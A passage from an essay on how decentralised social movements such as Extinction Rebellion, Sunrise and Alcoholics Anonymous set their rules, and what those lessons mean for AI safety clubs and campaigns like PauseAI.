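Freeman (1979) observed in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations* that leaders or committees often don't decide how a movement acts, because most movements lack hierarchical control. The sit-ins of 1960 spread because students in one town imitated students in another. Imitation is fast, but imitators may leave out something important, such as the training in nonviolence that kept a sit-in from turning into a brawl.

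Front-loading is meant to make imitation more reliable. Founders fix a movement's story, strategy and rules before they launch it, so that new groups can act without asking permission. This approach is central to Momentum, an American training programme for organisers that dates from the mid-2010s. Its trainers wanted to combine the patience of community and union organising with the speed of mass protest. They drew on Otpor, the student movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000 and taught new branches a common method. Momentum calls the fixed part a movement's DNA. A small team spends months writing it, then teaches it in large training sessions, after which the founders are supposed to give up control.

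**Extinction Rebellion**, a climate group that began in Britain in 2018, set three demands and ten principles. The demands were that the government tell the truth about the climate emergency, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and be led by a citizens' assembly. Anyone who accepted the principles, including nonviolence, could act in the group's name. Another principle was to avoid blaming and shaming individuals, and PauseAI's two organisations later quarrelled over a similar issue.

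In October 2019 a few activists used that freedom to climb on top of London underground trains during the morning rush hour. Commuters dragged a man off a train roof. Many members had objected beforehand because the trains were electric public transport and the passengers were people going to work. But the action was nonviolent, so it broke no obvious rule, and nobody had the authority to cancel it. The principles didn't set out who decides when an action would damage everyone else in the movement.

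As it grew, the British organisation relied more on teams with written mandates, so that members could see which team was responsible for what. In January 2023 it announced that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic and would put "attendance over arrest". That April it held a four-day gathering in London, supported by about 200 other organisations, and estimated that tens of thousands of people came. In the United States, members split over the fixed demands. The American organisation added a fourth demand, about justice for vulnerable and indigenous people, and in 2020 members who objected set up a rival called Extinction Rebellion America.

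The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate campaign launched in the United States in 2017, came directly out of Momentum's training. Its founders wrote a story about politicians in the pay of fossil fuel companies, a plan that combined protest with elections, and a set of principles. A handful of young people could start a local "hub", choose their own targets and use the Sunrise name. In November 2018 Sunrise members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, soon to be Speaker of the House, to demand a Green New Deal, and within months there were hundreds of hubs.

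The founders' plan ran only until about the 2020 election, and afterwards Sunrise began a long effort to rewrite its strategy and structure. In *Understanding Sunrise* (2022), co-founder William Lawrence explained some of what had gone wrong. Hubs were free to run their own actions but had little say in the national strategy that staff and founders pursued in their name. Members who disagreed with it could ignore it or complain publicly. Sunrise had relied on local freedom instead of democracy, which worked poorly once people wanted to change the plan.

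Both movements grew much faster than they could have if every group had waited for approval. Letting groups act without approval mainly avoids delay and the resentment volunteers feel when a distant office turns them down. It saves less in staff time. If 300 groups each proposed one action a month and a central team spent half an hour on each, the work would take 150 hours a month, or about one full-time job. A movement could keep most of the benefit by requiring a quick check only for actions that might hurt other groups. Someone could have phoned a few London commuters' groups, or other chapters, to ask about the trains.

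The harder problem is deciding who may change the fixed part, the DNA, and when. Founders can give the DNA an expiry date and say in advance how local groups will vote on the next version. That would have suited Sunrise, whose plan had an obvious end, and it would suit AI campaigns even better because their demands go out of date so quickly.

### A fellowship with no government

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) has held together a much larger network for much longer, with very little central authority. It began in Ohio in 1935 and now has more than 100,000 groups around the world, in which people who want to stop drinking help one another. Early groups quarrelled over money, membership and publicity. Bill Wilson, a co-founder, collected what they had learned into twelve Traditions, which he published in 1946. Members approved them at an international convention in 1950.

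Several of the Traditions deal directly with the relations between groups:

| Tradition | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Second | Leaders are trusted servants and do not govern |
| Fourth | Each group is autonomous except in matters affecting other groups or AA as a whole |
| Sixth | No group lends the name or money to an outside enterprise |
| Seventh | Every group supports itself and declines outside contributions |
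| Ninth | AA has no governing organisation, but may create service boards answerable to those they serve |
| Tenth | AA takes no position on outside issues |

AA's fourth tradition lets each group run its own affairs unless its actions affect other groups or AA as a whole. A group can choose to meet at dawn, read aloud or sit in silence, but selling AA-branded cures would affect everyone. The seventh tradition removes the most common source of outside control by having groups decline outside contributions, even generous gifts with no conditions attached. AA even limits how much its own members may give each year, so that no rich member becomes indispensable.

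AA has a central office, which publishes books and answers letters, and an annual conference of delegates from North America. Both can advise groups but can't command them. The sanctions are mild, because a group removed from a local directory keeps its room and its members and mainly loses the newcomers who would have found it there. In 2011 the body that coordinates AA in Toronto removed two groups from its directory because they had rewritten the Twelve Steps to leave out God. The groups went on meeting. One member took the matter to Ontario's human rights tribunal, and the groups returned to the directory in 2017.

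A fellowship for mutual help, such as Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), is easier to hold together than a campaign, for reasons that have little to do with the wording of its rules. Members get something personal from each meeting, without waiting for a distant victory. Ten people can help one another stay sober whether or not a group across town is doing well, and they rarely have to agree on anything urgent. AA can also avoid subjects that split other movements, because its Tenth Tradition bars it from taking positions on outside issues. A campaign such as PauseAI couldn't adopt that rule, because it exists to take positions. Self-funding is also easier for a fellowship, because a meeting needs only a room and some coffee, while a campaign needs lobbyists, lawyers and travel.

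Recovery groups can also keep members for decades. Someone sober for thirty years may still come every week and remember why the group adopted a rule, while the student who wrote an AI safety club's rules usually graduates within three years.

### What transfers to AI safety

An AI safety reading group resembles an AA meeting in that it is small and cheap, its members come partly for one another's company, and most of what it does affects no one outside the group. AA's Fourth Tradition, which gives each group autonomy except in matters affecting other groups or AA as a whole, would suit a network of such groups almost unchanged. The Seventh, which asks groups to support themselves and decline outside contributions, would be much harder to apply. A few student clubs could pay for their own food, but without outside funding they would lose the mentors, retreats and research placements that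 are a large part of why ambitious students join.

Gamson's results don't apply to these clubs, because a reading group has no opponent who might accept it or grant its demands. The results are relevant to campaigns, although campaigns may have much less time than the groups he studied. His sample covers almost a century and a half, and many of the groups had aims, such as union recognition, that they could pursue again after a defeat. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may face a single crisis and have no chance to try again. Goldstone's emphasis on timing is therefore more relevant to them, and a slow, careful split of the kind NOW had time for would do them more harm.

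The finding about removing opponents from power is also hard to apply. A campaign to close AI companies permanently resembles the kind that usually failed, while a campaign for a pause would leave them in existence. But companies that depend entirely on building more powerful systems might see little difference between a pause and closure. Campaigners can at least avoid demanding that particular executives go, which would widen the conflict.

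Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, a summary of a later review, reports limited evidence that a unified front or a consistent message helps protesters. It recommends nonviolence, larger protests and, where campaigners can create them, favourable outside conditions. These findings are compatible with the reanalyses of Gamson's data, which concerned whether organisations broke apart. A coalition may not need a shared message, as long as its member groups don't split over internal disagreements.

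The findings of the Sierra Club study and Freeman transfer most easily, because every local group, whatever its cause, has leaders who can share work or hoard it and friends who talk between meetings. However, the Sierra Club study assumes a stable group of volunteers whom leaders can train over years, and a campus club would have to fit that training into a few terms.

Piven and Cloward's advice depends on protesters having something to withhold. Workers in the 1930s could stop the assembly line, and tenants could stop paying rent, but most people who march against AI have nothing to withhold that would quickly hurt the companies. Customers could cancel subscriptions, but only in very large numbers would this matter. Researchers and engineers inside the laboratories could stop work, but few of them belong to a protest chapter, and many first heard about AI safety in a student club.
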